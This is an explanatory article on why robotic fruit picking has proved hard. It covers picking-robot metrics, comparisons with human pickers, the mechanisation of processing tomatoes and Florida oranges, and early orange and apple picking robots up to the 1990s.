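# Robotic Harvesting and the Misjudgment of Which Tasks Are Easy for Machines

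## What picking a fruit demands of a machine

In robotic harvesting, a machine finds the fruit and moves its own arm or gripper to pick it. Engineers have worked on such machines since the 1960s, mainly because picking takes so much labour. Labour makes up about 38.5% of the variable costs of growing fruit in the United States (Vougioukas, Karkee and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanization Efforts in Fruit Harvesting*). Washington State's apple orchards employ an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 seasonal workers a year (USDA Economic Research Service, *Advancements in Apple Picking*).

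Machines that replace hand picking harvest either in bulk or selectively. Bulk harvesters remove the whole crop at once by shaking or cutting. Selective harvesters pick individual ripe fruits and leave the rest on the plant, as human pickers do. Bulk machines are fast, but they handle fruit roughly, so their crop goes mostly to processing. *CLASP* (Xia, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a blueberry robot, cites measurements in which 16% to 26% of machine-shaken blueberries had severe bruises even when caught on soft surfaces, compared with 1% to 4% of hand-picked berries. Shaking also brings down unripe berries that a crew would have picked on a later pass.

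By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but people were still picking most fresh fruit by hand. In November 2024 AIFS's *Research Directions for High-Performance Harvesting Robots* (2024), a talk summary from a research institute for AI in food systems, reported that the share of apples harvested by machine was close to zero. About six months later Vougioukas and colleagues knew of no robot that tree fruit growers had adopted commercially, and in September 2026 Xia and colleagues described the fresh blueberry harvest as almost entirely manual. Most people would have expected machines to master fruit picking first, since nearly any adult can pick an apple and very few can prove a new theorem. Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is easier to get machines to do adult reasoning tasks than to give them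 the perception and movement of a small child.

### One pick, step by step

To pick one fruit, a robot has to find it, judge whether it is ripe, locate it in three dimensions, plan a path to it, grip it, detach it and put it down unbruised. In *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance*, Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues (2026) describe a two-armed machine in enough detail to follow a pick from start to finish. They tested it in two commercial orchards in Washington State in October 2025.

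Fruit is hard to find mainly because leaves, branches and other fruit hide it (occlusion). Vougioukas and colleagues cite estimates that a camera at a single viewpoint captures 40% to 70% of the fruit on a citrus tree, and 78% to 92% on apple trees trained on a V-shaped trellis. Software cannot detect fruit that is missing from an image, but a robot can move its camera or take a new picture after clearing the outer fruit. Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to draw a box around each apple in a picture. They tuned it to miss as few apples as possible, because later checks can discard a false detection, but the robot never tries to pick an apple that the network misses. The network found 84% of the apples in their orchard images. After a filter removed duplicate and implausible boxes, 81% of the apples were still detected, and 97% of the remaining boxes held a real apple.

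Their robot did not judge ripeness and tried to pick every apple within reach. That works if nearly all the fruit is ready on the same day. Blueberries ripen at different times within a single cluster, and Xia and colleagues sorted them by force instead of colour. Their gripper closes two soft bands around the cluster and rolls them, tugging on many berries at once. In field measurements, ripe berries came off at an average pull of 0.66 newtons and unripe ones at 2.47, so a pull between the two should take mostly ripe fruit. The standard deviations were 0.32 and 0.66 newtons, so the two ranges are separate at one standard deviation from the average but overlap slightly at two. Any single setting will probably leave a few ripe berries behind or take a few unripe ones.

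An ordinary photograph gives the direction of a fruit but not its distance. Zhu and colleagues used a time-of-flight camera, which works out distance from the travel time of light. The average error was about 1 millimetre for fully visible apples and about 9 millimetres for partly hidden ones, where it exceeded 27 millimetres in one case in twenty. In laboratory tests, their suction cup could still attach when its centre was up to 15 millimetres off, so the error for a partly hidden apple can exceed that tolerance.

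A robot may detect a fruit that its arm cannot reach. *Learning What Can Be Picked* (2026) reports that a substantial portion of the apples detected in the field were beyond the arm's reach. In *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), a branch or wire below a kiwifruit could block the arm. An arm can push through leaves and thin shoots, but the apple robot's motion planner did not distinguish them from branches and wires because it had no model of the tree. It only kept the arm from hitting the robot's own frame. The arm sometimes struck a branch on the way in and shifted the apple before the cup reached it, and branches sometimes knocked the apple off the cup on the way out.

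To grip an apple, the arm stops 10 centimetres short of it, opens the vacuum valve and creeps forward for one second. The cup can catch the fruit anywhere along that line, which makes up for some of the error in location. *HarvestPoint-ACT* (2026) shows how much depends on these last few centimetres. In its tests, which used artificial fruit on a mock-up canopy, four learned policies (neural networks that turn camera images into robot movements, trained on demonstrations or trials) reached the chosen fruit in 76% to 84% of attempts but never picked it. A fifth, given an explicit target point, picked it in 88% of attempts.

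Once the cup holds the apple, the cup turns 180 degrees to bend and break the stem. Twisting takes much less force than a straight pull, and pulling also shakes neighbouring apples. The arm then swings to a foam-lined ramp and releases the apple, and cushioned conveyors carry it to the bin. The fruit can still bruise at each transfer.

### How to score a picking machine

Four measures cover most of what a grower needs to know. Picking efficiency is the share of harvestable fruit on the plant that the machine picks. Success per attempt is the share of picking attempts that succeed, and it ignores fruit the machine never tries to pick. Cycle time is the time in seconds between one picked fruit and the next, for one arm or for the whole machine. Damage rate is the share of fruit the machine bruises, cuts, drops or strips of its stem.

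Success per attempt, like any score that counts only some of the fruit, is easily mistaken for picking efficiency. *Improvements to and large-scale evaluation of a robotic kiwifruit harvester* (Williams, Ting and colleagues, 2019) reports that in a trial with over 12,000 kiwifruit, the machine harvested 86.0% of the reachable fruit and 55.8% of all the fruit. These figures imply that only about 65% of the crop was within reach. Both scores are correct, but a grower who bought the machine because of the higher one would still need people to pick the other 44%. Food Processing's *Apple-picking robot tackles fruit harvesting shortage* gives a Monash University robot a score of more than 85%, based on an even narrower group: reachable apples that the robot's own vision system had identified.

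Success rates also depend on how retries are counted. Zhu and colleagues reported 80.0% success over 1,738 attempts, counting each attempt separately. *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (2025) reports 80.7% and 79.7% in two orchards for the group's previous robot, but it counts an apple as a success even if the robot needed several tries. The newer robot is therefore probably better, although the scores are similar. Both scores leave out apples the robot never tried to pick, so neither is a picking efficiency. If the newer robot detected 81% of the apples in the orchard, as it did in the test images, and tried each once, it would pick about 65% of the crop, before any deduction for apples out of reach. Second tries and fresh images would raise that figure.

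Cycle times also need careful reading. The 21.5 seconds in *HarvestPoint-ACT* is an average over successful attempts only, so it excludes time lost on failures. Zhu and colleagues measured 7.53 seconds per arm in the orchard. Indoors, with both arms working on simulated apple positions, the machine took 3.65 seconds per attempt. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, an arm with a 7.53-second cycle and 80% success needs about 9.4 seconds per apple picked.

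A robot's damage rate depends on which injuries are counted. Zhu and colleagues inspected one batch of apples after a month in cold storage and found bruises on 2.4% to 4.9% of the robot's fruit, compared with 1.3% of hand-picked fruit. That is a good result, but about 34% of the robot's apples in the same batch had lost their stems, and 12% to 19% had punctures, compared with 6.5% of hand-picked apples. If all these injuries count as damage, the robot's rate is at least a third. Apples without stems are saleable, but some retailers' cosmetic guidelines exclude them.

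Vougioukas and colleagues tie the steps of a pick to the final score with a simple formula. They write picking efficiency as a product of five shares:

picking efficiency = perceived × reachable × detached × retracted × conveyed

Each share is a fraction of the fruit that made it through the previous step. The robot perceives some of the harvestable fruit, can reach some of what it perceives, and so on down to the fruit that arrives in the bin undamaged. Multiplying the shares therefore gives the fraction of harvestable fruit that arrives undamaged, whether or not failures at different steps are related. If all five shares are 95%, the result is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%.

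To pick 95% of the crop, a robot must succeed with about 99% of the fruit at each of the five steps, since the fifth root of 0.95 is 0.990. Going from 77% to 95% overall means cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% at every step. Improving a single step does little if another is weak. With four steps at 99% and one at 70%, the robot picks 67%. Vougioukas and colleagues, drawing on a 2014 review of fifty harvesting robots, report picking efficiencies of 50% to 84% for single-arm machines in apples and citrus. This corresponds to an average success rate of roughly 87% to 97% per step, so components that each look very good in isolation can still leave a large part of the crop on the tree. Designers can also move losses from one step to another. A robot that skips awkward fruit will detach a higher share of what it reaches, but its overall picking efficiency may not change.

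### The human benchmark

Two workers picking apples from a moving platform in Pennsylvania averaged 0.72 and 0.73 apples a second, or about one every 1.4 seconds, according to Good Fruit Grower's *Pacing platform pickers*. Each of Zhu and colleagues' robot arms takes 7.53 seconds per apple, so it would take between five and six arms to match one of those workers, even if no attempt failed. The trial lasted only a few days, but the gap is so wide that its exact size hardly matters.

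Pickers with ladders are slower. Brown's *Opportunities to lift harvest efficiency and lower safety risks* summarises a video study of four apple pickers in the United States who spent 76% of their time picking, about 13% moving and climbing ladders, and 11% walking to and from the bin. Only about 30% of the picking time went on removing the apple from the tree. Reaching in took longer than coming back out with the apple. Brown attributes this to the time a person needs to pick out a fruit and work out a way to it, so perception and planning evidently take time for people as well as machines.

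The human benchmark for a robot also depends on the orchard. WSU Tree Fruit's *WSU Virtual Cherry Field Day Cherry Harvest Efficiency Trials* presents trials in which workers picked cherries twice as fast from trees in a newer training system called UFO as from traditional trees. UFO is a type of fruiting wall, a thin, flat canopy that makes fruit easy to see and reach. A grower who replants to suit a robot may therefore make the competing hand crew faster too.

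People are selective and gentle as well as quick. The human picker in Xia and colleagues' trials took 55 blueberries a minute, and 98% of them were ripe. These figures measure speed and selection but not how much fruit pickers missed, so how completely people pick has to be assumed. Because kiwifruit is valuable, a machine can drop very little of it and still break even. Ting (2018), in *Comparison between Selective and Non-selective Kiwifruit Harvesters for Economic Viability*, calculated that a machine in New Zealand would have to bring in at least 95% of the green kiwifruit it detached and 97% of the more expensive gold kind.

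### Four meanings of "hard"

When people call fruit picking easy and mathematics hard, they may have any of four things in mind.

Felt effort is how demanding a task seems to the person doing it. Spotting a red apple among leaves takes no deliberate thought, so picking seems mentally easy, but it is physically demanding. In the study that Brown summarises, more than half of the activities in apple picking, including bending to empty a 20-kilogram bag into a bin, scored above the level at which posture becomes a safety concern.

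Training time is how long a person needs to learn the task. A research mathematician studies for many years, while farms rely on seasonal workers who don't need years of study.

Engineering difficulty is the work needed to build a machine that does a task to a given standard, and it depends as much on the standard as on the task. Vougioukas and colleagues date the technical demonstration of robotic fruit picking to 1985, when researchers used a camera to detect fruit and an arm with a gripper to pick it. Picking 95% of the crop at a useful speed without bruising it is much harder. Bulk harvesting is easier to engineer because the machine does not have to choose among fruits.

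Relative cost is how the machine's cost compares with a worker's for the same job. AIFS notes that a harvesting robot should replace several people to justify its price, so a machine can work quite well and still be a bad purchase. Higher wages make the same robot a better buy even without technical progress, and Vougioukas and colleagues expect robotic harvesting to become economic for some fruits if labour costs keep rising.

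Confusing these meanings leads to errors in both directions. How easy picking feels and how quickly people learn it are poor guides to engineering difficulty, so a forecaster who relies on them will expect picking robots too soon. But an orchard full of human pickers is also weak evidence that the engineering has failed, because cheap labour can keep a capable machine out of the field, and a small research budget can delay a machine that engineers already know how to build.

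## Redesigned plants and bulk harvesters, 1940s to 1970s

Bulk harvesters reached farms decades before any picking robot, and the best known of them harvests tomatoes. Huffman (2012), in *The Status of Labor-saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting*, calls California's tomato harvester the most storied success in the field. During the 1960s it took over the harvest of almost all the state's processing tomatoes, which canneries turn into sauce, juice and ketchup, although it did not pick them the way a person does.

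### Breeding a tomato for the machine

In 1942 Jack Hanna, who studied vegetable crops at the University of California's Davis campus, started breeding tomatoes that would ripen together and survive mechanical handling. Coby Lorenzen, an agricultural engineer, joined him in 1949 to work on a machine to harvest them, according to UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors*.

Tomato vines of the time kept growing and setting fruit, so crews often went through a field several times, picking into 50-pound boxes. Hanna selected for vines that set most of their fruit within a short period and for fruit tough enough to withstand the machine (Miyao and Hartsough, 2010, *History of Mechanized Harvesting of Processing Tomatoes in California*). The tomatoes also had to come off the vine easily when the machine shook it.

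Lorenzen's harvester cut the whole plant at soil level and lifted it into a shaker, which knocked the fruit off the vine. About a dozen workers rode on the machine and threw out green tomatoes, blemished ones and clods of earth. A conveyor carried the rest to bins on a trailer alongside. Blackwelder, a Californian company that had earlier pioneered mechanical sugar beet harvesting, licensed the design and showed the first commercial machine in 1960. It advised growers to plant VF145, a variety from Hanna's programme. The work had taken almost two decades, even though tomatoes are an annual crop and give a breeder a new generation every year.

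Growers were slow to buy the machine because they had plenty of pickers. The bracero programme, an agreement between the United States and Mexico, brought Mexican workers to American farms for short periods from 1942 to 1964. In a 1969 talk printed with Sims's *Introduction to the Symposium*, Roy Bainer, the dean of engineering at Davis, estimated that Mexican nationals had normally picked about 85% of the processing crop. Once the programme ended, the machine spread within a few seasons.

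| Year | Harvesters in California | Share of the processing crop harvested by machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 25 | 0.5% |
| 1963 | about 60 | about 1% |
| 1965 | 250 | 20% |
| 1966 | 512 | 70% |
| 1968 | over 1,450 | 95% |
| 1970 | about 1,300 | 99.9% |

The figures for 1963 and 1968 come from de la Peña (2013), and the 1970 machine count from Soundings' *Revolution in the Tomato Industry*. The rest are in The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021), a museum's history of the machine. The shares are more believable than the machine counts, which imply that each harvester's share of the crop rose by about 70% between 1965 and 1966 and then halved. Kim, Schaible and colleagues, in *Economic Impacts on Consumers, Growers, and Processors Resulting from Mechanical Tomato Harvesting*, put the 1961 share at 4%. Twenty-five machines could hardly have harvested that much, since ten times as many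 harvested only 20% in 1965. All these sources show that nearly all of the change happened within about five years.

Zepp and Bainer explained the speed of adoption differently. In *Wages, Mechanization, and Employment in Harvesting Florida Tomatoes*, Zepp (1973) credited what he called a systems approach, in which one team developed the variety, the growing method and the machine together. He contrasted this with the cotton picker, which engineers invented without also working on the cotton plant and which took nearly twenty years to come into wide use. Bainer emphasised the labour supply, and thought it almost certain that growers would still have been picking by hand in 1969 if workers had remained plentiful. He also pointed to prototype lettuce and asparagus harvesters that nobody used because growers could still recruit enough workers.

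The dates support Bainer on timing. Growers could buy both the machine and the variety from 1961, yet machines harvested less than 10% of the crop when the programme stopped, and 80% three years later. But if Hanna and Lorenzen had started work only in 1964, the shortage would not have produced a harvester by 1966. Research on the wider economy is consistent with this. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, found no sign that ending the programme raised farm wages or employment across the United States. Employers instead adopted methods that needed less labour, where these existed, and changed their mix of crops.

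### Which parts of picking the machine skipped

The harvester skipped most of the steps in picking by hand. It cut and collected the whole plant, so it did not have to locate tomatoes behind leaves or reach around stems. But it destroyed the vines in a single pass, which made it useless for crops that ripen over many weeks.

Workers on the machine still had to separate ripe fruit from unripe by eye, although Hanna had reduced this work by breeding plants whose fruit mostly ripened together. The first harvesters therefore saved less labour than their reputation suggests. Miyao and Hartsough report that a hand crew of 30 strong workers could pick 75 tons a day, while a machine with over a dozen sorters harvested the same amount in ten hours. By Huffman's figures, harvest labour fell from 5.3 hours a ton in the 1950s to 2.9 with the early machines, a drop of about 45%.

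The larger saving came in the mid-1970s, when manufacturers added electronic colour sorters. These detected the colour of each tomato and blew the green and rotten ones aside with jets of air. Together with better shakers, flatter fields and newer varieties, they cut the sorting crew to between two and four people and harvest labour to 0.4 hours a ton. Machines could judge ripeness in the 1970s partly because the tomatoes were on a conveyor, at a known distance from the sensor and clear of the foliage. A robot in an orchard has to judge fruit that may be half hidden.

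Huffman notes that canneries also accepted damage that shops would have refused, because the fruit was going straight into processing. For the same reason, growers could shake tart cherries, wine grapes and processing berries off their plants. A US Department of Agriculture report, *Mechanizing the Harvesting and Orchard Handling of Fruits* (1964), estimated that six men with shakers could harvest as many cherries as 33 hand pickers.

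Farms had to change as well. De la Peña writes that tomato growing moved from small fields around Sacramento and Davis towards Fresno, which had flat land and the steady irrigation that the machine required. The price of a harvester eventually reached $200,000, so a farmer needed a large acreage to justify buying one.

### Lost work and the lawsuit

Brandt and French (1981), in *An Analysis of Economic Relationships and Projected Adjustments*, modelled the processing-tomato industry with and without the mechanical harvester and estimated that it had displaced nearly 20 million hours of seasonal labour by 1977. That is about 40,000 seasonal jobs at 500 hours per ten-week job, the conversion they use elsewhere. They expected electronic sorters to remove another 4.4 to 5.4 million hours a year.

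Cheaper harvesting also led to more canning, and new cannery and assembly jobs made up for much of the loss. Total employment in the industry was higher after mechanisation than before because demand for tomato products had grown so much, but in the model, employment was lower with the machine than without it under every assumption about labour costs. Consumers paid 5% to 15% less for tomato products than they would have with hand harvesting. Kim and colleagues valued the gains from 1960 to 1977 at $297 million to $733 million for consumers and $70 million to $197 million for growers. They left out the cost to displaced workers.

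Those gains went to a shrinking group of growers. By 1971 the number of tomato farmers had dropped by 82%, according to The Henry Ford. The United Farm Workers, a labour union, asked California's legislators for a moratorium on labour-displacing research until someone had studied its social effects, according to Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land*. In 1979 opponents sued the University of California for developing the harvester with public money, arguing that the machine put people out of work and benefited only large producers, according to Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*.

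### Shaking oranges in Florida

Florida's orange growers had similar reasons to want a machine. They sold most of their crop for juice, and the citrus harvest usually needed more than 20,000 seasonal workers. The industry worried about finding them, so from 1957 it supported a research project at the University of Florida. Whitney (2006), one of the engineers who worked on the project, tells its history in *Mechanical Harvesting*.

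In the early 1960s the engineers tried devices that touched the fruit, many of them designed to copy how a hand picker separates an orange from the tree. These usually removed less than 70% of the crop, because large canopies and thick limbs kept them from reaching far enough into the tree. The engineers then turned to machines that removed fruit in bulk by shaking the limbs, trunk or foliage, or by blasting the tree with air. Shakers removed up to 90% of the oranges.

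That removal rate did not account for damage to the next crop. About half of Florida's oranges were Valencias, which carry next year's young fruit while this year's crop is ripe. Shaking late in the season also brought down some of the young fruit and cut the following harvest by up to 40%. The researchers therefore used a measure they called harvesting efficiency, which compares the machine's recovery with that of hand picking and includes the loss in later yield. A shaker that removes 90% of the crop and reduces the next crop by 10% has an efficiency of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If the same shaker reduced the next crop by 40%, its efficiency would be 54%.

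Engineers could get better results by changing the shaking motion. Long strokes of six to eight inches, at four or five shakes a second, removed the most ripe fruit with the least harm to the young fruit. Foliage shakers, designed to shake only the part of the tree that bears most of the fruit, removed 80% to 90% of ripe Valencias but reduced the next crop by 15% to 20%. Their harvesting efficiency averaged 75%.

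A ripe orange stays firmly attached to its stem, so a machine must shake the tree hard enough to risk damaging it. Researchers therefore sprayed trees with chemicals that loosen the fruit before harvest. A chemical that loosened only ripe oranges would have removed the machine's need to select fruit, much as breeding did for tomatoes. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency cleared Acti-Aid for oranges going to processing, but it damaged young Valencia fruit. Another chemical, CMNP (trade name Release), suited Valencias. In one trial it raised the harvesting efficiency of limb shakers from about 66% to between 80% and 85%. The agency allowed experimental use of CMNP but never approved it for sale.

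Approval of the chemicals might not have been enough, because cool weather, or rain within two hours of spraying, usually made them ineffective. Spraying cost 10 to 25 cents per 90-pound box, and the oranges spoiled unless they reached the processor within seven to ten days. Under the best conditions one machine operator did the work of five pickers, but none of the systems proved economically feasible. Machine harvesting in this period peaked in 1974–75 at 220,000 boxes, less than 0.1 percent of the 284 million boxes of citrus Florida produced in 1980.

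Funding cuts and freezes ended the research, and the machines' performance had little to do with it. In the late 1970s federal policy turned away from labour-saving farm technology, and the Department of Agriculture cut its funding sharply. Severe freezes in the 1980s then killed or damaged so many groves that interest in harvesting machines faded, and the projects ended by the middle of the decade. Some of the best results date from just before that. In a five-year study with loosening chemicals, a trunk shaker reached nearly 100% harvesting efficiency on Hamlins, an earlier-ripening orange, and 91% on Valencias when the harvest came before the young fruit was half an inch across. Those results depended on chemicals and careful timing, so they don't show that a grower could have made money.

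The industry tried again from 1995 to 2012, spending between $1 million and $2 million a year, and three systems came into limited commercial use, according to UF/IFAS's *Citrus Mechanical Harvesting*. Huffman reports that machines picked about 7% of the harvested orange acreage in 2008–09 and a smaller share afterwards. The loosening chemical was still not approved. Citrus greening, a disease that kills orange trees, had also reached Florida, and growers did not want to shake trees that were already sick. Over the same years, Californian growers successfully used a similar trunk shaker on plums for processing, which come off the tree much more easily when ripe.

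### How much of the surroundings can change

Tomatoes and oranges both went to factories that could accept some damage, and growers of both feared running out of workers. But tomato plants were easier to change. A tomato grower can sow a new variety the next spring, while an orange grove stands for decades, and Florida's growers could not quickly give up a type of tree that produced half their crop. How hard a task is to mechanise therefore depends on how much people can and will change its surroundings, as well as on the movements and judgments the task requires.

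Fridley wrote in *Tree Fruit and Grape Harvest Mechanization Progress and Problems* (1969) that mechanising a fruit harvest takes a working machine, a modified plant, and adapted handling and processing, and that failure in any one of these can block it. Sugar beet is another case where several of these changed at once. When workers were scarce during the Second World War, Californian growers accepted a crude harvester and specially processed seed, and factories accepted badly trimmed beets. According to Bainer, machines harvested the whole crop by the end of the war.

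The changes can extend to what shoppers expect. Huffman describes an experimental harvester for fresh sweet cherries that depended on short, Y-shaped trees, a loosening chemical and customers willing to buy cherries without stems. Fruiting walls for apples are a milder change of the same kind. The approach has spread widely. Huffman cites an estimate that machines harvested 75% of American vegetables and melons and 55% of fruit in 2000, with much higher shares for processing crops than for fresh ones.

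Fresh tomatoes are a useful test, because they are the same species and growers had a closely related machine. Zepp studied two harvesters that Florida researchers had tried out on fresh-market tomatoes. One was a modified version of the processing harvester, cost about $30,000 and needed a crew of 11 to 17 people. Like the original, it went through the field once and destroyed the vines. Zepp estimated the cost per ton at different minimum wages:

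| Minimum hourly wage | Hand picking, per ton | Modified processing harvester, per ton |
|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | $28.00 | $32.57 |
| $1.60 | $31.70 | $32.17 |
| $1.90 | $35.39 | $31.78 |
| $2.20 | $39.09 | $31.39 |

The estimated cost of machine harvesting fell slightly as wages rose because it included the value of fruit lost in harvesting. Each lost tomato cost the grower less when wages were higher, since the grower avoided the higher cost of picking and packing it by hand. Machine and hand harvesting cost the same at a minimum wage of about $1.64, and Congress was then considering raising the farm minimum to $2.20 within three years.

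Zepp expected the machine to harvest at most 10% of Florida's crop within four to six years, even though those numbers suggested it would take over. Hand pickers were still available, and the first growers to switch would bear the cost of the early mistakes. Also, in an irregular winter, fields planted a week or two apart can mature together and leave one machine with too much to harvest at once. A grower with a hand crew can hire more people for those days.

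His caution was justified. Eight years later, Zahara and Johnson were still comparing the two methods in *Cost comparison of hand and mechanical harvest of mature green tomatoes* (1981). In 2012 Huffman counted fresh tomatoes among the crops whose harvesting machines were largely experimental. The same year, *Evolution of Conservation Tillage Systems for Processing Tomato in California's Central Valley*, by Mitchell, Klonsky and colleagues, described the state's fresh-market crop as hand-harvested.

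The end of the bracero programme applied to fresh-tomato growers too, so a labour shortage alone cannot explain why processing tomatoes mechanised and fresh ones did not. The most likely reason is that buyers had different standards. A cannery accepts a tomato with a small bruise or split, but a shop may be unable to sell it. Fresh fruit also usually earns more per ton, which helps growers afford pickers. By Zepp's estimates, however, the modified harvester came close to paying its way, so cheap labour and caution may have held it back as much as bruising did. Selling a crop fresh does not in itself prevent mechanisation. Machines harvest potatoes, which withstand rougher handling than ripe fruit, for both the fresh market and processing.

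Apples, peaches and strawberries sold fresh are soft, and buyers inspect each one closely. The Department of Agriculture conceded in its 1964 report that the equipment for harvesting fresh-market fruit was not yet satisfactory, but expected the problem to "eventually yield to research." Later that decade, engineers began to propose robots that would pick these fruits one at a time.

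## The first picking robots, 1960s to 1990s

While some engineers were learning to shake oranges off trees, others proposed machines that would pick them one at a time. C. E. Schertz and G. K. Brown were among the first. They wrote about the problem in *Research on: Mechanization of Citrus Harvesting* (1965), published in the University of California's farming journal, and in 1968 they discussed harvesters that would handle each fruit separately. To find the fruit, they suggested using a sensor that might tell an orange from a leaf by the light each reflects.

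Engineers also needed to know where on a tree the fruit hangs. Researchers built a three-dimensional model of fruit positions on half an orange tree, and the University of California (1965) printed a picture of it in the same issue. A later patent cites a study of trees averaging no more than five metres tall. In that study, 90% of the fruit was within a metre of the canopy's surface and 90% was in the lowest four metres, so at least 80% met both conditions. When the trees were divided into zones 30 centimetres square, about 68% of zones held one fruit, 18% held two and the rest held three to seven. By these figures, 40% to 45% of the oranges were alone in their zone, and the others had a neighbour close enough to hide them or get in the way.

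Florida's citrus was harder for robots to pick. According to Whitney, well over half of it grew on trees 20 to 30 feet tall before the freezes of the 1980s.

Some early devices picked without finding individual fruit. One, an auger (a rotating spiral inside a tube), trapped oranges and severed them. Sumner and Hedden, in *Performance of an Auger Picking Head for Harvesting Fresh Market Oranges*, found that it removed 60% to 85% of the fruit, depending on where the fruit was on the tree. It took 7 to 13 minutes a tree, and the time rose with the tree's surface area, which suggests the machine had to work over the whole canopy instead of going from orange to orange.

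### Aiming an arm at an orange

A single camera cannot measure distance, so designers in the 1980s had the arm start from the point where the camera took the picture and extend along the line of sight to the orange. The arm would then meet the orange however far along that line it hung. Aiming the arm took only two angles, which could be worked out from the orange's position in the picture.

Tutle's *Robotic fruit harvester* describes a machine based on this idea, which the American aerospace company Martin Marietta sought to patent in the early 1980s. A trailer would carry several box-shaped modules, each about three metres square and open towards the tree. A camera at the centre of the opening would photograph the canopy using a flash bright enough to make sunlight unimportant. Its filter would pass only red and orange light, which ripe citrus reflects at least four times as strongly as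 green fruit. The camera would then move aside, the base of a telescopic arm would take its place, and the arm would extend towards each bright spot in turn.

The picture would have been coarse, with 256 pixels across three metres and an orange four to nine pixels wide, so the head of the arm needed its own sensors. A beam of light would bounce off the fruit onto a detector divided into quarters, which would show whether the arm was off centre. When the fruit touched a contact switch, four grippers would close, and the head would nod and then twist to break the stem. If the head met a branch that would not give way, the arm would retreat.

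A patent is not evidence that a machine worked. Martin Marietta later assigned this one to Tutle, and Google Patents lists it as lapsed for unpaid fees, so it probably never had much commercial value.

### Harrell's orange picker

Roy Harrell, an engineer at the University of Florida, used a robot to pick oranges in the groves. *Evaluated Mechanical Harvesting Systems*, a history from the university's agricultural institute, UF/IFAS, credits him with the first use of colour vision in robotic fruit harvesting. *A Machine Vision System for the Apple Harvesting Robot*, by Bulanon, Kataoka and colleagues, reports that earlier researchers had worked from black-and-white pictures. A shaded orange can be as dark as a sunlit leaf, or darker, so brightness alone is a poor guide. Colour also changes with the light, but less than brightness does.

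Harrell's software classified pixels statistically as fruit or background by their colour. An operator could teach it which colours to accept by marking examples. The camera set its exposure only by the light on the orange it was tracking, so bright sky behind the fruit did not turn it into a silhouette. The software calculated the target's size and position from each image, 60 times a second.

The camera was mounted in the end-effector, the device at the tip of the arm. When the orange was in the middle of the picture, the end-effector was pointing at it. If the orange drifted left, the controller swung the arm left, checked the next image and corrected again. Engineers call this visual servoing, or closed-loop control, because the result of each movement feeds into the next. An ultrasonic sensor measured the distance to the fruit. The end-effector then detached the orange with a rotating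 lip and caught it in a sock.

The live image helped most when oranges were swinging in the wind or because the arm had brushed a branch. An orange moving at 20 centimetres a second travels about 3 millimetres between two of Harrell's images, but a robot that looks once and then reaches for a full second may arrive 20 centimetres from the fruit. Harrell needed simple image processing to update the images this quickly. Mehta, MacKunis and Burks point out in *Nonlinear Robust Visual Servo Control for Robotic Citrus Harvesting* that very bright or cloudy days may require more elaborate processing, which would slow the updates and make a moving fruit harder to follow.

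The robot could pick ripe Valencias and leave next year's young fruit on the tree, which the shakers could not do reliably. In principle, it could harvest oranges for the fresh market too. In the grove, its single arm took 3 to 7 seconds to pick an orange, though Whitney's later history gives 3 to 4 seconds. The fastest picks met the 3-second cycle that Harrell's cost analysis called for, but the slowest took more than twice as long.

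### The price of a missed orange

Harrell published that cost analysis in 1987, while he was still developing the machine. He estimated that robotic picking would cost about 50% more than hand picking. The share of fruit the robot missed affected the result more than any other factor, including arm speed.

A simplified calculation, with round numbers that are not Harrell's, shows why. Suppose a box of oranges is worth $6 before picking costs, and a hand crew picks the whole crop for $2 a box. The grower keeps $4 for each box grown. A robot that picks 75% of the crop must do so for 67 cents a box to leave the grower equally well off, because 0.75 × (6 − 0.67) is 4. The break-even cost rises to $1.29 a box if the robot picks 85% of the crop, and to $1.79 if it picks 95%.

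A faster arm lowers the cost of the fruit it picks but doesn't reduce the amount it leaves on the tree. The grower could send people in to pick the rest, but they would have to carry ladders to every tree for a quarter of the usual harvest, and each box would cost more than in an ordinary pick. The Spanish researchers Moltó, Pla and Juste took a similar view in *Vision Systems for the Location of Citrus-Fruit in a Tree Canopy*. They name an efficient vision system as one of the main conditions for making automated citrus harvesting profitable, and say that it should locate as much of the fruit as possible with few mistakes.

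### Robots in France, Spain and Japan

By the mid-1980s, Antoine Grand d'Esnon and his colleagues in France had developed MAGALI, a robot that picked golden apples. Vougioukas and colleagues probably mean this machine when they date the first demonstration of robotic fruit picking to 1985. A single camera scanned the tree vertically until it detected an apple. A hydraulic arm with three joints then extended along the line of sight until a photoelectric sensor detected the fruit. The robot did not correct its aim as the arm extended, so it could miss an apple that moved after the camera had detected it. Mehta and colleagues describe Harrell's closed loop as an attempt to overcome this weakness.

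MAGALI's developers had an industrial partner, the manufacturer Pellenc et Motte. The company and CEMAGREF, a French government institute for agricultural engineering, filed a European patent application that lists Pellenc, Montoya and Grand d'Esnon (1988) as inventors. Farm Show's *Fruit-Picking Robot* describes a CEMAGREF apple picker that chose ripe fruit by colour, plucked it by suction and laid it in a foam-covered trough. According to the magazine, the institute thought the idea could eliminate the need for human fruit pickers.

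The French then moved to oranges. In 1987 they joined Spanish institutions and companies in CITRUS, a project under the European research programme Eureka, because growers in Spain were running short of skilled pickers. *Robotic harvesting of citrus* divides the work into two stages. By 1990 the partners had shown that an arm guided by colour vision could pick single oranges. They then tried to turn this into a reliable machine that a grower could afford, and tested several prototypes in the field. The second stage was harder, and problems remained after several years. Like MAGALI, the robot reached for each fruit along a straight line from the camera.

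Another Spanish group built a machine called Agribot that relied on a person to find the fruit, the step that machines did worst. *Design and implementation of an aided fruit‐harvesting robot (Agribot)* (1998) describes how an operator drove the harvester and pointed out each fruit with a laser range-finder, which measures distance with a beam of light. The computer then calculated the fruit's position, chose an efficient picking order and controlled the arm and its gripper, which cut the stem. Because the operator had to point at every fruit, the machine could save much labour only if one person could keep several arms busy. The group tested Agribot in a laboratory, on artificial trees.

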